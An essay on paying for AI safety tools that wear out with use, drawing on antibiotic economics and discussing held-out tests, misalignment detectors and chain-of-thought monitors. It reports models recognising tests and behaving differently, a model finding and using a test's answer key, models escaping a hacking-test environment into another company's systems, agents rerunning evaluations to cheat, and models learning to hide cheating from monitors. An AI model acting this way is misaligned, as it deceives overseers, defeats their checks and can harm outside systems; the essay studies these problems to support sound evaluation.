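# Paying for AI safety tools that lose value the more they are used

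## Why a tool that should rarely be used is hard to pay for

Doctors hold back a last-resort antibiotic for infections that ordinary antibiotics no longer cure, because every course of treatment gives bacteria another chance to become resistant. A company that sells the drug by the dose therefore earns little while doctors are careful with it. Some tools for checking whether an AI system is safe may have the same problem. A private test, or a detector of bad behaviour, can lose value as developers use it, so its makers may be unable to support themselves by charging for each use. All of these are reserve tools, meaning tools that people keep for the cases that matter most because each use causes wear, a loss in the tool's later value.

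Medicine has by far the longer record of trying to pay for such things, so it is the place to start.

### Payment by the dose

Antibiotic resistance comes from natural selection. In a large population of bacteria, a few may carry a gene that lets them survive a given drug. The drug kills the rest, the survivors multiply, and some of them spread to other patients. Nobody who takes, prescribes or sells the drug bears the resulting harm. *Optimal subscription models to pay for antibiotics* describes this as a tragedy of the commons, in which people run down a shared resource, here a treatment that works, because each of them gains from using it while the loss falls on everyone. *Missing Pieces of the Puzzle to Address Market Failures for Antibiotics* (Hawkins, Towse and Adler, 2025) reports that 1.27 million deaths worldwide were attributable to resistance in 2019.

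Doctors respond with stewardship: rules and habits that limit who gets a drug, when and how often. Clinicians want to hold a new antibiotic back until other options run out, according to *Achaogen bankruptcy raises worry over antibiotic pipeline*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The market is also small from the start. *Delinking Investment in Antibiotic Research and Development from Sales Revenues* (Outterson, Gopinathan and colleagues, 2016) points out that primary care accounts for over 80% of antibiotic prescriptions, while a drug against highly resistant bacteria should be used in hospital, for patients whose infection a laboratory has identified. Those patients take it for days or weeks, whereas people with diabetes take a drug for life. The sales may also come too late for the developer. Demand for the new drug rises if resistance to older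 ones spreads, but Hawkins and colleagues note that the patent may have expired by then, leaving the revenue to makers of generic copies.

A high price could in principle make up for small volumes. In American hospitals it mostly has not, and Blewett, Kocher and Shady (2019), in *How to Cure the Antibiotic Industry's Profitability Infection*, explain why. The hospital receives a lump sum for each admission, which depends on the diagnosis, and keeps whatever it does not spend. An expensive antibiotic therefore comes straight out of its margin. (Two of these three writers work for a venture capital firm that had invested in Achaogen, the company whose story follows, so they have a stake in the argument.)

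The costs do not shrink along with the sales. In *Landscape of Post-Marketing Requirements Under the Pediatric Research Equity Act for Antibiotics*, Selig, Aminu and colleagues (2025) put them at $242 million to $622 million for the five years after an antibiotic's launch, against revenue of roughly zero to $80 million in the first nine quarters. Nearly all of them work for Melinta, an antibiotic maker. Their figures leave out spending before launch. Estimates that cover the drug's whole life are not much better. *From discovery to preparedness*, a review of the field, reports that the net present value of a newly approved antibiotic (expected income minus expected cost, in today's money) lies between about minus $50 million and plus $100 million, compared with $700 million to over $1 billion for a typical cancer drug. According to the review, these numbers come from different years and models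 and show the direction of the gap better than its size, but the gap is wide enough to remain despite those differences.

### Achaogen

The standard example is Achaogen, a Californian company that did nearly everything the public funders hoped for. Its antibiotic plazomicin (sold as Zemdri) treats complicated urinary tract infections and works against some bacteria that survive the strongest drugs in common hospital use. *A decade of incentives to promote antibiotic development* (Moran, 2019) lists an $8 million grant from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, in 2009; $56 million from private investors in 2010; and $73.9 million from the stock market in 2014. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a US government agency, added $124 million according to the Times Free Press, or nearly $150 million according to Blewett and colleagues. The company was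 worth over $1 billion on the stock market in 2017, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved plazomicin in June 2018.

Sales of Achaogen's antibiotic plazomicin came to only $0.8 million from its launch in July 2018 to the end of that year, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Antibiotics biotech hits the wall in difficult times for market* (2019). The company lost $186 million over the year, and its cash fell from $164 million to $31 million. It filed for bankruptcy on 15 April 2019 (Achaogen, 2019). In June, bidders bought virtually all of its assets for $16 million. A month later, the World Health Organization added plazomicin to its list of essential medicines.

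The amount spent on the drug is less certain than most retellings suggest. The Times Free Press gives $1 billion over 15 years. BioCentury's *Cipla's withdrawal of antibiotic marketing application latest sign of AMR market failure* (2020) says that Achaogen raised more than $500 million from BARDA and private investors. Achaogen's accounts are closer to the lower figure. Its accumulated losses were $373 million at the end of 2017 and rose to about $559 million with the 2018 loss. Government contracts paid for further work that does not appear in those losses, but even with that added, the total seems to be under $1 billion, and it covers all of the company's work, not just plazomicin. Even on the lowest of these estimates, the first half-year of sales repaid less than a fifth of one per cent of the cost.

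Stewardship probably does not explain all of this. Alan Carr, an investment analyst quoted by Moran, said investors had expected Zemdri to find a role because the polymyxins that doctors already used against the same resistant infections are toxic. Instead, polymyxin use stayed level and Zemdri was "essentially not used at all". Careful rationing is a poor explanation, since these were the patients for whom doctors would save such a drug. Carr raised questions about labelling, hospital reimbursement, the size of the sales effort a launch needs, and how treatment guidelines get updated. A payment that offset only the effects of stewardship might not have saved the company.

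Cipla, an Indian drug maker, acquired plazomicin for a tiny fraction of what it had cost to develop. But in July 2020 it withdrew its application for European approval because, BioCentury reported, the cost of meeting the regulator's requirements made the drug commercially unviable there. Low sales can therefore fail to cover even the upkeep of a finished product, so a payment has to fund supply as well as invention. The product itself had little wrong with it. *Resistance to Plazomicin*, a review of 55 laboratory studies, found six that gave a resistance rate for unselected series of samples from the main group of target bacteria. The rates ranged from 0% to 9.4%.

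Other companies with approved antibiotics have struggled as Achaogen did. Tetraphase, based in Boston, went from a market value of nearly $2 billion to under $10 million. Henry Skinner, in CIDRAP's *We must address the market challenges behind microbiome-sparing antibiotics*, adds that Iterum Therapeutics announced in 2026 that it would wind down seven months after bringing its antibiotic to market. Failures like these have made investors wary. Skinner reports that companies developing antibacterial drugs received 0.6% of the about $26 billion that went into venture-backed biotechnology companies in 2024.

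### Two failures, one price

Outterson and colleagues find two faults in the way the world pays for antibiotics. The reward for developing a new one is too small, and because the reward depends on sales, it encourages overuse of the drugs that reach the market. Paying more per dose helps with the first problem but worsens the second.

Suppose that a tool costs $100 million to develop and keep available, and that it should be used 1,000 times over its life. At $10,000 a use, careful buyers pay $10 million in all, so no sensible firm would develop it. At $100,000 a use, they pay $100 million and the firm breaks even. But the firm can also hire salespeople, each of whom costs $200,000 a year and talks buyers into ten uses a year that they could have done without. Those ten uses bring in only $100,000 at the low price but $1 million at the high price, so at the high price the firm keeps hiring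 until buyers become much harder to persuade. The extra uses wear the tool out. Cutting the price back to $10,000 would remove the reason to hire salespeople, but the firm would then take in only $10 million, a tenth of what the tool costs.

The case assumes that buyers do not pay the price themselves, as when an insurer covers it. Buyers who do pay it will hold back, as American hospitals do under their lump sums. That is a crude substitute for stewardship, because a hospital protecting its margin has a reason to avoid the drug even for a patient who needs it. The DISARM Act, a bill before the US Congress that Blewett and colleagues favoured, would have let Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pay hospitals extra for using a qualifying antibiotic. Such a measure would probably have helped Achaogen, but it would also have tied the extra money to use.

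### Three AI safety tools that may wear out

A **held-out test** is a set of questions or tasks that developers keep out of a model's training. If developers adjust a model until it scores well on a public test, the score may mean that the model behaves better, or only that it now fits that test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, studied AI agents that devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents worked to improve scores on several public safety tests at once. The researchers then used a held-out test to help them decide whether the improvement was general, and for the strongest methods it did carry over. If the agents had then used the held-out score to choose their next methods, they would have been optimising for that test too.

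A **misalignment detector** is a method for finding out whether a model has aims or habits that its developers did not intend. It is used for validation, which means deciding whether to accept a finished model or discard it. Developers could instead train against the detector, using its verdicts to change the model. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that a developer who finds misalignment can reject the model and try another approach, so halting AI development and training against the detector are not the only options. Its author concedes that a weak detector helps little. If 1% of candidate models are aligned, and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a model that passes still has only about a 2% chance of being aligned, and the detector would be almost useless if use weakened it further.

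The third tool is **readable reasoning**. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and people or other programs can check this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of trouble. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this a "new and fragile opportunity" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) gives the example of a monitor that reads the text and stops the model if it starts to reason about a specific dangerous capability. The text need not be a full or accurate record of how the model reached its answer, because irrelevant remarks and hidden reasoning on harmless tasks don't interfere with this use. The monitor becomes useless if the model doesn't write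 its reasoning down or writes it in a form the monitor cannot read.

An outside firm can write a held-out test or build a detector and charge for access, much as Achaogen sold a drug. Readable reasoning is harder to sell this way. A firm can sell a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, but only the model's developer can keep that reasoning readable. Payment for doing so would have to go to the developer, who is also best placed to make the reasoning unreadable.

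### Push, pull and delinked payment

Funders have two broad ways to support a product that the market neglects. Push funding, usually a research grant, pays for the work in advance, whether or not anything comes of it. Pull funding is a promise to pay later, and only for a result that meets stated terms. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, recommends pull funding when funders know what they need but not who can best supply it.

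Achaogen had plenty of push funding. Grants and government contracts paid for plazomicin's development through trials and approval, but this support ran out just as the firm had to manufacture, distribute and sell the drug. AI safety also has push funding. The *AI Safety Fund*, supported by the leading AI companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has made grants for research, including work on the outside evaluation of advanced models.

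Pull funding alone does not solve the problem of overuse, because a pull payment can still rise with every unit sold. An advance market commitment, a promise to buy or subsidise a set quantity of a product that does not yet exist, suits a vaccine because more doses generally do more good. For a reserve tool, it would reward the use that wears the tool out. Delinked payment, which does not depend on how much of the good anyone uses, removes this incentive. In the made-up case above, a funder would pay the firm its $100 million outright and set the charge per use at the cost of supply. Extra sales would then earn the firm no profit, so it would have no reason to hire a salesperson. NICE's *A new model for evaluating and purchasing antimicrobials in the UK* describes how the British health service already pays for some antibiotics with a fixed annual fee.

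Hawkins and colleagues stress that delinking works only if the expected payments exceed the expected cost of development, including the cost of capital and the chance of failure. A payment that is delinked from sales can still be too small to attract developers. Outterson and colleagues would also have the firm promise, in return for the money, not to overmarket the drug, so that restraint doesn't depend entirely on removing the firm's motive to sell.

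### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Antibiotic resistance is a side effect of use. It spreads because the surviving bacteria multiply, and no patient, doctor or drug company wants it to. The patient gains directly when the dose works. The user of a test, however, may want to wear it out. A developer who trains a model on leaked questions gets a better score because the test no longer measures what it used to, and that score may win customers or satisfy a regulator.

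Delinked payment can do less for AI safety tests than for antibiotics because it changes only the seller's motives. That helps a lot with antibiotics, since doctors already have professional reasons to prescribe them sparingly. With a safety test, the greater pressure to overuse it may come from the developer being tested, whose motives stay the same. A flat fee could even encourage more use, because once a developer has paid for access, each further attempt at the test is free. AI therefore has to rely more than medicine does on rules about who may use the tool and how often.

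Chen and his colleagues used a held-out test on their own work because they wanted to know whether their methods were good. A company about to release a model also has reasons to want an accurate result, so the contrast is only partial. Still, the motive to spoil a test is strongest when someone else will act on the score.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no delinked payment scheme for AI safety tools. In August the Center for Global Development proposed pull schemes worth $10 billion to $12 billion to the new philanthropists of the AI boom. The proposals include antiviral drugs and a vaccine against methane from livestock, but no AI safety tools. The essay *Pulling on AI Safety with Money* argues for pull funding in the field, and its author had seen "practically nothing" on the subject. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy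 Press, comes closest to a worked proposal. It would have the leading AI companies pay into a common fund for outside assessments. This is meant to free assessors from financial dependence on the companies they assess, but it doesn't by itself separate payment from use. If the fund paid per assessment, assessors would still earn more each time they used the test.

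## Checking whether a tool wears out, and how fast

Anyone designing a payment for a safety tool should first check whether the tool wears out. If it works as well on the thousandth use as on the first, its maker can charge per use like any other supplier, and nobody gains from limiting its use.

Use can wear a tool out in four ways. Developers may train a model against it. They may try many models and keep the one that scores best. The contents of a test may reach a model through publication, a leak or the model's own searches. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

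A test can also become too easy as models improve. The scores look much the same as when a test wears out from use, rising until they no longer separate good models from bad ones. Chen and colleagues left out any safety test on which the starting model already scored 0.9 out of 1, because too little room remained to show an improvement. Use does not cause this kind of loss, so rationing cannot prevent it. If anything, a test that will be too easy in a year is worth using heavily now. Fresh questions of the same kind and difficulty can show which problem a test has. If models have become too capable for the test, they will do well on the new questions too, but if they only fit the old questions, they will do worse.

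### Rejecting models and training them

Matt MacDermott, who wrote the essay on misalignment detectors discussed earlier, thinks that using a tool for validation differs in kind from training against it and isn't just a gentler form of training, although both favour models that pass. He gives a made-up example to show why.

A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, and one idea in ten works. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 1,000 models trained using ideas picked at random, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% before the test. Only 180 of the 1,000 models pass, so a developer who discards every model that fails has to train between five and six models, on average,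 to get one that passes.

Suppose instead that the developer penalises the model during training whenever it fails the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that for any misaligned model that fails, there is a very similar and equally misaligned one that passes. Training will then probably find that similar model, and the chance that the result is aligned stays near 10%. The 50% figure follows from arithmetic, but he does not claim to have proved the 10% figure, because it depends on the path that training takes.

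In the example, rejecting models does not wear out the test. The hundredth candidate faces the same error rates as the first, because each candidate comes from a fresh random idea and the developer learns nothing from the failures. But real developers look at which ideas scored well and try more like them, which makes validation somewhat more like training. MacDermott accepts this but thinks the effect is small in practice, since researchers who use validation scores this way run into much less trouble than those who train on them.

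The 2% chance in his weaker case comes from the same calculation, since doubling odds of 1 to 99 gives 2 to 99. Two independent tests as good as the one in the main example would raise the 50% to 90%.

A reader of the essay objected that training ideas probably succeed or fail together. Alignment may be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes at the first attempt still has only a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first model fails and the second passes, the chance is back to 10%, because the failure was evidence that nothing works. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will eventually get a pass whether or not the ideas work, so the pass alone is no evidence of alignment. The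 reply was that testing matters when some ideas work and others don't, which is probably the case even if alignment is fairly easy. That seems right, but a pass still means little unless the developer also reports how many models failed before it.

### Picking the best of many scores

Selection also misleads when scores are noisy, because the highest of several scores will on average be above the true level, even if all the versions tested are equally good. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the leaderboard let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, Google tested 10 private versions on the main leaderboard, and Meta tested 27 shortly before it released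 Llama 4.

To see how large the effect could be, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points or more, so these pairs can't give a reliable figure for the average gain. They do show that luck can move a model several places, and a company with 27 entries has many more chances to be lucky. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.)

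So far the harm is to the published score, not to the leaderboard itself, because new voters will ask the next model new questions. If every company had to publish all its scores, as Singh and colleagues recommend, readers could adjust for the number of attempts.

But each entry also lets the developer see some of the questions. In their own trial, the researchers could collect 5.9% of the leaderboard's prompts with one version and 19.4% with three. They also found that raising the share of leaderboard data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test made of similar questions from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. This is wear in the full sense, because the model improved far more on the test than in general.

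AI agents also repeat runs in the hope of a higher score if nobody stops them. Chen and colleagues used a monitor to check the 1,601 training methods that their automated researchers tried, and found cheating in 39. In 26 of those, the agent had just run the same model again for this reason. A count of uses has to include these repeats.

### Leaks, and what secrecy can stop

The usual defence against leaks is to keep the questions private. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, divide contamination into five types and argue that a private test prevents only one of them. They organise the types by remedy, but the cause matters more for a payment scheme, because rationing use can slow only the contamination that use causes.

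| Type | What reaches the model | Does using the test cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test questions, in any wording, through training data | Yes, if users copy, publish or leak them |
| Derivative | The published material that the questions came from | No |
| Temporal | The outcome of an event that the test asks the model to predict | No, it comes with time |
| Distributional | So many similar questions that the model can follow a familiar pattern without the intended reasoning | Mostly not, though published examples add to it |
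| Acquired | The answers, which the model finds during the test | Partly, since every run is another opportunity |

Suppose the questions in a private test of clinical genetics were written from published case reports. Models have probably trained on those reports, so the test is contaminated on the day it is finished. A funder would gain nothing by paying for restraint in its use, and sealed testing, in which nobody outside the testing body sees the questions, would not help either.

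Acquired contamination has become a practical problem as models have gained access to tools. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. While taking a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed from the odd form of the questions which test it was, then found the answer key and used it. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking skill broke out of their closed environment and into another company's systems, though accounts differ on whether they got an answer key there. Angulo and colleagues point out that this type of contamination is specific to a single run. The maker of a test cannot certify in advance that no model will look up the answers, so whoever runs the test has to check the records each time.

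Published documents do little to show how worn a test is. Angulo and colleagues had two outside readers review model reports, test papers and third-party evaluations. Of the 38 documents that qualified, about 5% fully described their controls against direct contamination, and none addressed all five types of contamination. The percentages are rough because the readers often disagreed, especially on whether the acquired type applied at all, but better agreement probably wouldn't make the results look much better.

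### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters because the model may then behave better than it would in real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed four models from 2025 in the role of a research assistant inside an AI company, with chances to sabotage safety research. It found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test, unprompted, in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

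Opus's outputs mentioned the possibility of a test less often than Sonnet's, but when the researchers asked the models directly to pick out the test records from the real ones, Opus did slightly better.

The institute also built a more realistic setting, which imitated a coding tool that Anthropic sells. On ordinary programming tasks, the models could hardly tell its records from those of real work. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the sabotage tasks, the models could still tell the difference, because an unusual request, such as reducing another model's tendency to preserve itself, is a clue however convincing the setting. This would matter less if real users made the same requests, because the model would then be as likely to mistake real work for a test, and the test would still be a fair guide to its behavior in real use.

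A model's remarks about being tested are a poor measure of whether it detects a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models whose weights anyone can download. In every model, a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could separate test prompts from ordinary users' prompts well above chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the prompts the probe rated most test-like were hardly more likely to produce a remark about testing. Figures from Anthropic, collected by Vishwarupe and colleagues, support the same conclusion. Internal signs of recognition appeared in about 26% of the problems in one coding test and 16% of another test, against under 1% of real conversations. In a separate alignment test, about 9% of a newer model's transcripts mentioned the possibility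 of being tested.

Recognition matters mainly because it can change a model's behaviour, as OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, found. When they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, it acted covertly more often. Vishwarupe and colleagues, who report this result, propose measuring the effect directly, as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in ordinary use. In their made-up example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the difference is minus 20 percentage points, so its real rate is 25%, far above the 10% limit it seemed to meet. Running the same test more often would give a more precise estimate of the 5% without revealing the problem.

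It is less clear that models learn to recognise a test because it has been used. Heidari and colleagues examined two of their models at several stages of training and found that both already distinguished tests from ordinary use internally before any fine-tuning. The distinction grew stronger at the first stage of fine-tuning and then levelled off. If models learn most of this from general text, limiting the use of one test will do little to preserve it, because it loses value mainly as models get better at recognising tests in general. Publishing a test's scenarios and transcripts presumably makes it easier to recognise, but these studies don't measure how much easier.

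### The gap between optimised and held-out tests

The most direct measurement of wear comes from the automated researchers of Chen and colleagues. For each test they worked out how much of the available headroom a training method closed:

headroom closed = (new score − starting score) ÷ (perfect score − starting score)

A method that reaches a perfect score closes 100%, and one that makes the model worse gets a negative figure.

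In a side experiment, the agents tried to make a model resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. They worked to raise the score on only one test, and their best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on it. Almost none of that gain carried over to two other tests of the same weakness that the agents had not worked on, where the method closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the headroom.

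Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round a model's refusals. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different test. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the headroom on the three tests. On measures the teams had not worked on, the winning methods changed the score by an average of less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The teams scored 453 methods, about 150 each, so about 150 attempts can be enough for a test's score to stop reflecting what the test is meant to measure.

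This is partly because a model can score well on a jailbreak test by refusing nearly everything. On one of the three tests, methods that failed a separate check on harmless requests closed 80.1% of the headroom, while those that passed closed 28.6%.

Keeping the questions from the agents did not prevent any of this. They submitted trained models and got scores back, and the scores were enough. (The tests were public ones, though, so the agents could look up their general form. A fully secret test might last longer.)

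Using a variety of tests did help. For all ten failures, the gains that carried over to held-out tests came from runs in which the agents had to improve on three to five tests at once and scored zero overall if any one test showed no gain. This suggests that a set of different tests wears out more slowly than any one of them would alone, and that a funder may get more from several modest tests than from a single excellent one.

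Wear may also get worse as scores climb. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different points in the ranking on two of the failures, using simulated conversations scored from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4, and the top-ranked method 5.7, so the audit found no detectable difference between the middle and the top. The researchers leave the question open because four methods on each of two failures are too few to settle it.

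The gap between the two kinds of test is a usable measure of wear, but some of it must come from other differences, since the held-out tests often also differed from the optimised ones in format or subject. The maker of a new test can avoid this problem by splitting its questions at random before anyone uses them.

### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide what the monitor looks for. People disagree about how much this should worry developers, particularly with interpretability tools, which examine how a model arrives at an answer.

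Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that developers should train on a model's final output and never on the techniques people use to find out how the model reached it, because people need those techniques to discover misbehaviour. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees about ordinary language models but allows an exception for a hypothetical design, loosely modelled on the brain, in which rewards change the system's goals without directly changing the beliefs that the tool is used to read.

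Others think the rule is too broad. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who argues that all training relies on some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. He sees no principled reason to accept a model's outputs as a stand-in but forbid using its internal workings, and would let experiments decide. The essay itself favours using some of these measures in training and reserving others for evaluation.

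*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) reviews perhaps the best experimental evidence that training a model against a tool need not wear the tool out. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes to reward a model for correcting or withdrawing claims it had made up. With the probes also running, the trained model was 58% less likely to make things up than the original, and the probes still worked after the training. According to the essay, honesty is easy to learn in this setting because a model can just say that it doesn't know. The outcome could be different where honest behaviour is harder to find.

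The same essay does not extend its defence to monitors of written reasoning. Researchers can train new probes on other data or other parts of the network, and hold some back. But monitors that all read the same text are much more alike, and if something disappears from the text, all of them will miss it.

Nearly everyone in this argument agrees that developers must keep some measure out of training, but they disagree about whether a developer can tell which measures are independent of one another. Training against one tool wears out only that tool if the others are independent of it, but may also wear out any that overlap with it, much as bacteria that resist one antibiotic often resist its chemical relatives. A company could ration its detector perfectly and still see it fail because a developer had trained against a competitor's. Wear therefore has to be estimated for a whole family of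 similar tools, and a scheme that pays only one maker for restraint may get very little for its money.

### Losing and restoring readable reasoning

Readable reasoning can deteriorate even if nobody uses a monitor. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of models from the same starting point, using three models, three tasks and no monitor. One of each pair received a reward that matched its instructions, and the other received a faulty reward, such as one for writing more words than the instructions allowed. The models with the faulty reward exploited it 87% of the time on average, and a monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of those cases.

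The faulty rewards were far more perverse than most real mistakes, since two of the three contradicted the instructions or the aim of the task. Milder faults may do less damage, but Yan and Hewitt doubt that developers of complex training tasks can avoid faulty rewards altogether. Rationing the monitor wouldn't prevent the damage, because using the monitor doesn't cause it. The developer would have to train more carefully. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies measure how readable their models' reasoning is and publish the results, and that, other things being equal, they avoid training the reasoning to "look nice". A funder could also pay for the published measurements.

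Some of the damage can be repaired. Yan and Hewitt had a language model infer what the faulty reward was rewarding, then put that description into the prompts during training. Their two measures of monitorability rose by averages of 24 and 42 percentage points. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to restore reasoning that had already become less useful. They added a round of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its answer. The model gets no feedback from any monitor, so it has no particular monitor to evade.

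One experiment started with a model trained to reason more briefly, which saves money but leaves out steps that a monitor needs. On a set of science questions, the extra training recovered 56.3% of the average loss and kept 80.2% of the savings. On two other sets of questions, it recovered 42.4% and 23.6% of the loss. Another experiment started with a small model trained to cheat on programming tasks while evading a monitor. The repair raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, with false alarms on 3.9% of the honest answers. It also reduced the model's rate of cheating from 86.3% to 26.6%.

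The case for rationing a tool is weaker if the damage from using it can be repaired. The reason to ration is the tool's user cost, the future value that one use today destroys, and being able to repair the damage limits that cost. Suppose that a round of training does $10 million of damage to a company's ability to monitor its model, and that $1 million of further training would undo 60% of it. The loss is then $5 million (the $1 million plus the $4 million of damage that remains), and rationing should be based on that figure rather than on $10 million. Doctors can stop using an antibiotic and hope that resistance fades, but they have no real equivalent of retraining.

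There is still a case for rationing, because a monitor that catches 37% of cheating misses most of it, the model in that experiment was tiny by current standards, and repair depends on someone noticing the damage. For leaked tests, the closest equivalent to repair is writing new questions. The price of doing so similarly limits the user cost, so a test that costs $50,000 to replace does not justify an elaborate scheme to protect it.

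### Estimating wear per use

The maker of a held-out test can estimate its wear with a fairly simple procedure:

1. Before the first use, divide the questions at random into two halves. Let developers use only the first half.
2. Log every use, including repeats, and record what the developer got back: a pass or fail, a score, or full transcripts.
3. At long intervals, run the newest model on both halves and subtract the second score from the first. The difference is the wear so far. Tell nobody the score on the second half, and don't check it often, because there are statistical limits on how many times anyone can reuse a test.
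4. Divide the growth in the gap since the last check by the number of uses in between.
5. Run both halves on a model whose developer has never had access to the test. If the same gap appears there, the halves differ in difficulty, or the first half has leaked.

Suppose a model starts with 40 points on each half. After 50 uses, its successor scores 80 on the first half and 70 on the second. The gap is 10 points, or 0.2 points per use. After another 50 uses, the scores are 95 and 72. The gap has grown by 13 points, or 0.26 per use, so the test is wearing out faster. If models had only become too capable for the test, both scores would have risen together and the gap would have stayed near zero.

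A detector has no questions to divide, so its maker can instead prepare a private set of models with known faults and check from time to time what share of those faults the detector still catches in new models that have them. For evaluation awareness, the figure to track is the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, and how it changes as more people use the test.

These estimates can be wrong if the log is incomplete, which is easy to miss. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the written reasoning of several Claude models to the training signal. One of them affected both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A log of authorised uses would have omitted this exposure and greatly understated the real amount of use. If a tool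 wears out faster than its logged use would predict, unrecorded use is the first thing to look for.

A tool's average score can also stay steady while the tool stops catching rare, serious cases. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses a similar accident at OpenAI and describes a hypothetical case in which the grader penalised a model for mentioning misaligned goals in about 15 of every million training episodes. The model might learn to leave out only those remarks, without changing its overall monitorability score. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this unlikely, but the possibility is a reason to report rare, serious cases separately from the average.

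The most misleading result is a gap of zero on a test that no longer works. This can happen if models have trained on the sources behind both halves, or if they recognise both halves as a test. Scores on both halves then rise together, as they would if the models had improved. Only evidence from outside the test can reveal the problem. Scores go up, but independent auditors find as many faults as before, or users keep reporting the behaviour that the test was supposed to rule out.

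## Working out how much use is best

A tool that loses value with use is still worth using whenever the benefit today is greater than the user cost, meaning the value that using it now takes away from later uses. The idea comes from the economics of mines and oil wells, where selling a tonne now leaves less to sell later. To work out the user cost of a safety test, its owner needs to estimate the wear per use, list the later decisions that will depend on the test, and judge roughly what the test is worth to each of them.

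### A hypothetical private test

Suppose an AI company expects to make ten decisions about whether to release a model. A private test at full strength adds $2 million to the value of each decision, because it catches some models that should not go out. Each use removes 5% of the strength the test has left. The test is therefore worth $2 million to the first decision, $1.9 million to the second and about $1.26 million to the tenth. In millions of dollars, the total is:

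2 × (1 − 0.95^10) ÷ 0.05 = about 16.05

Before the first release, one of the company's teams asks to run the test as a routine check, which would be worth $0.1 million. Running it costs almost nothing, but it would make the test 5% weaker for all ten release decisions, which would lose 5% of $16.05 million, or about $0.80 million. The company should refuse, because the check would destroy about eight times as much value as it creates.

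The release decisions meet the same standard. Using the test on the first release brings in $2 million and costs the other nine releases only about $0.74 million.

The routine check looks better when each use causes less wear. At 1% per use, the ten decisions are worth about $19.1 million in total and the user cost of the check is $0.19 million, so the company should still refuse it. At 0.5%, the user cost is just under $0.10 million and the check is just worth running. Misjudging wear by a factor of two can therefore reverse the decision, and most estimates will be at least that rough.

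The timing of the team's check also matters. After the tenth release, the test is no longer needed for more important work, so its user cost is zero, and the check would still bring in about $0.06 million. If the check can wait, the company should postpone it rather than forbid it. The company should also assess such requests together, because one routine check before each of the ten releases would bring in $0.66 million but reduce the test's value for the releases by $3.55 million.

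### Antibiotic effectiveness as a stock

The example assumes that every use takes the same percentage of the tool's value. Laxminarayan and Brown (2000), in *Economics of Antibiotic Resistance*, instead derive the rate of wear from how infections spread. They measure an antibiotic's effectiveness as the share of infections it can cure, w, and model w as a stock that treatment draws down.

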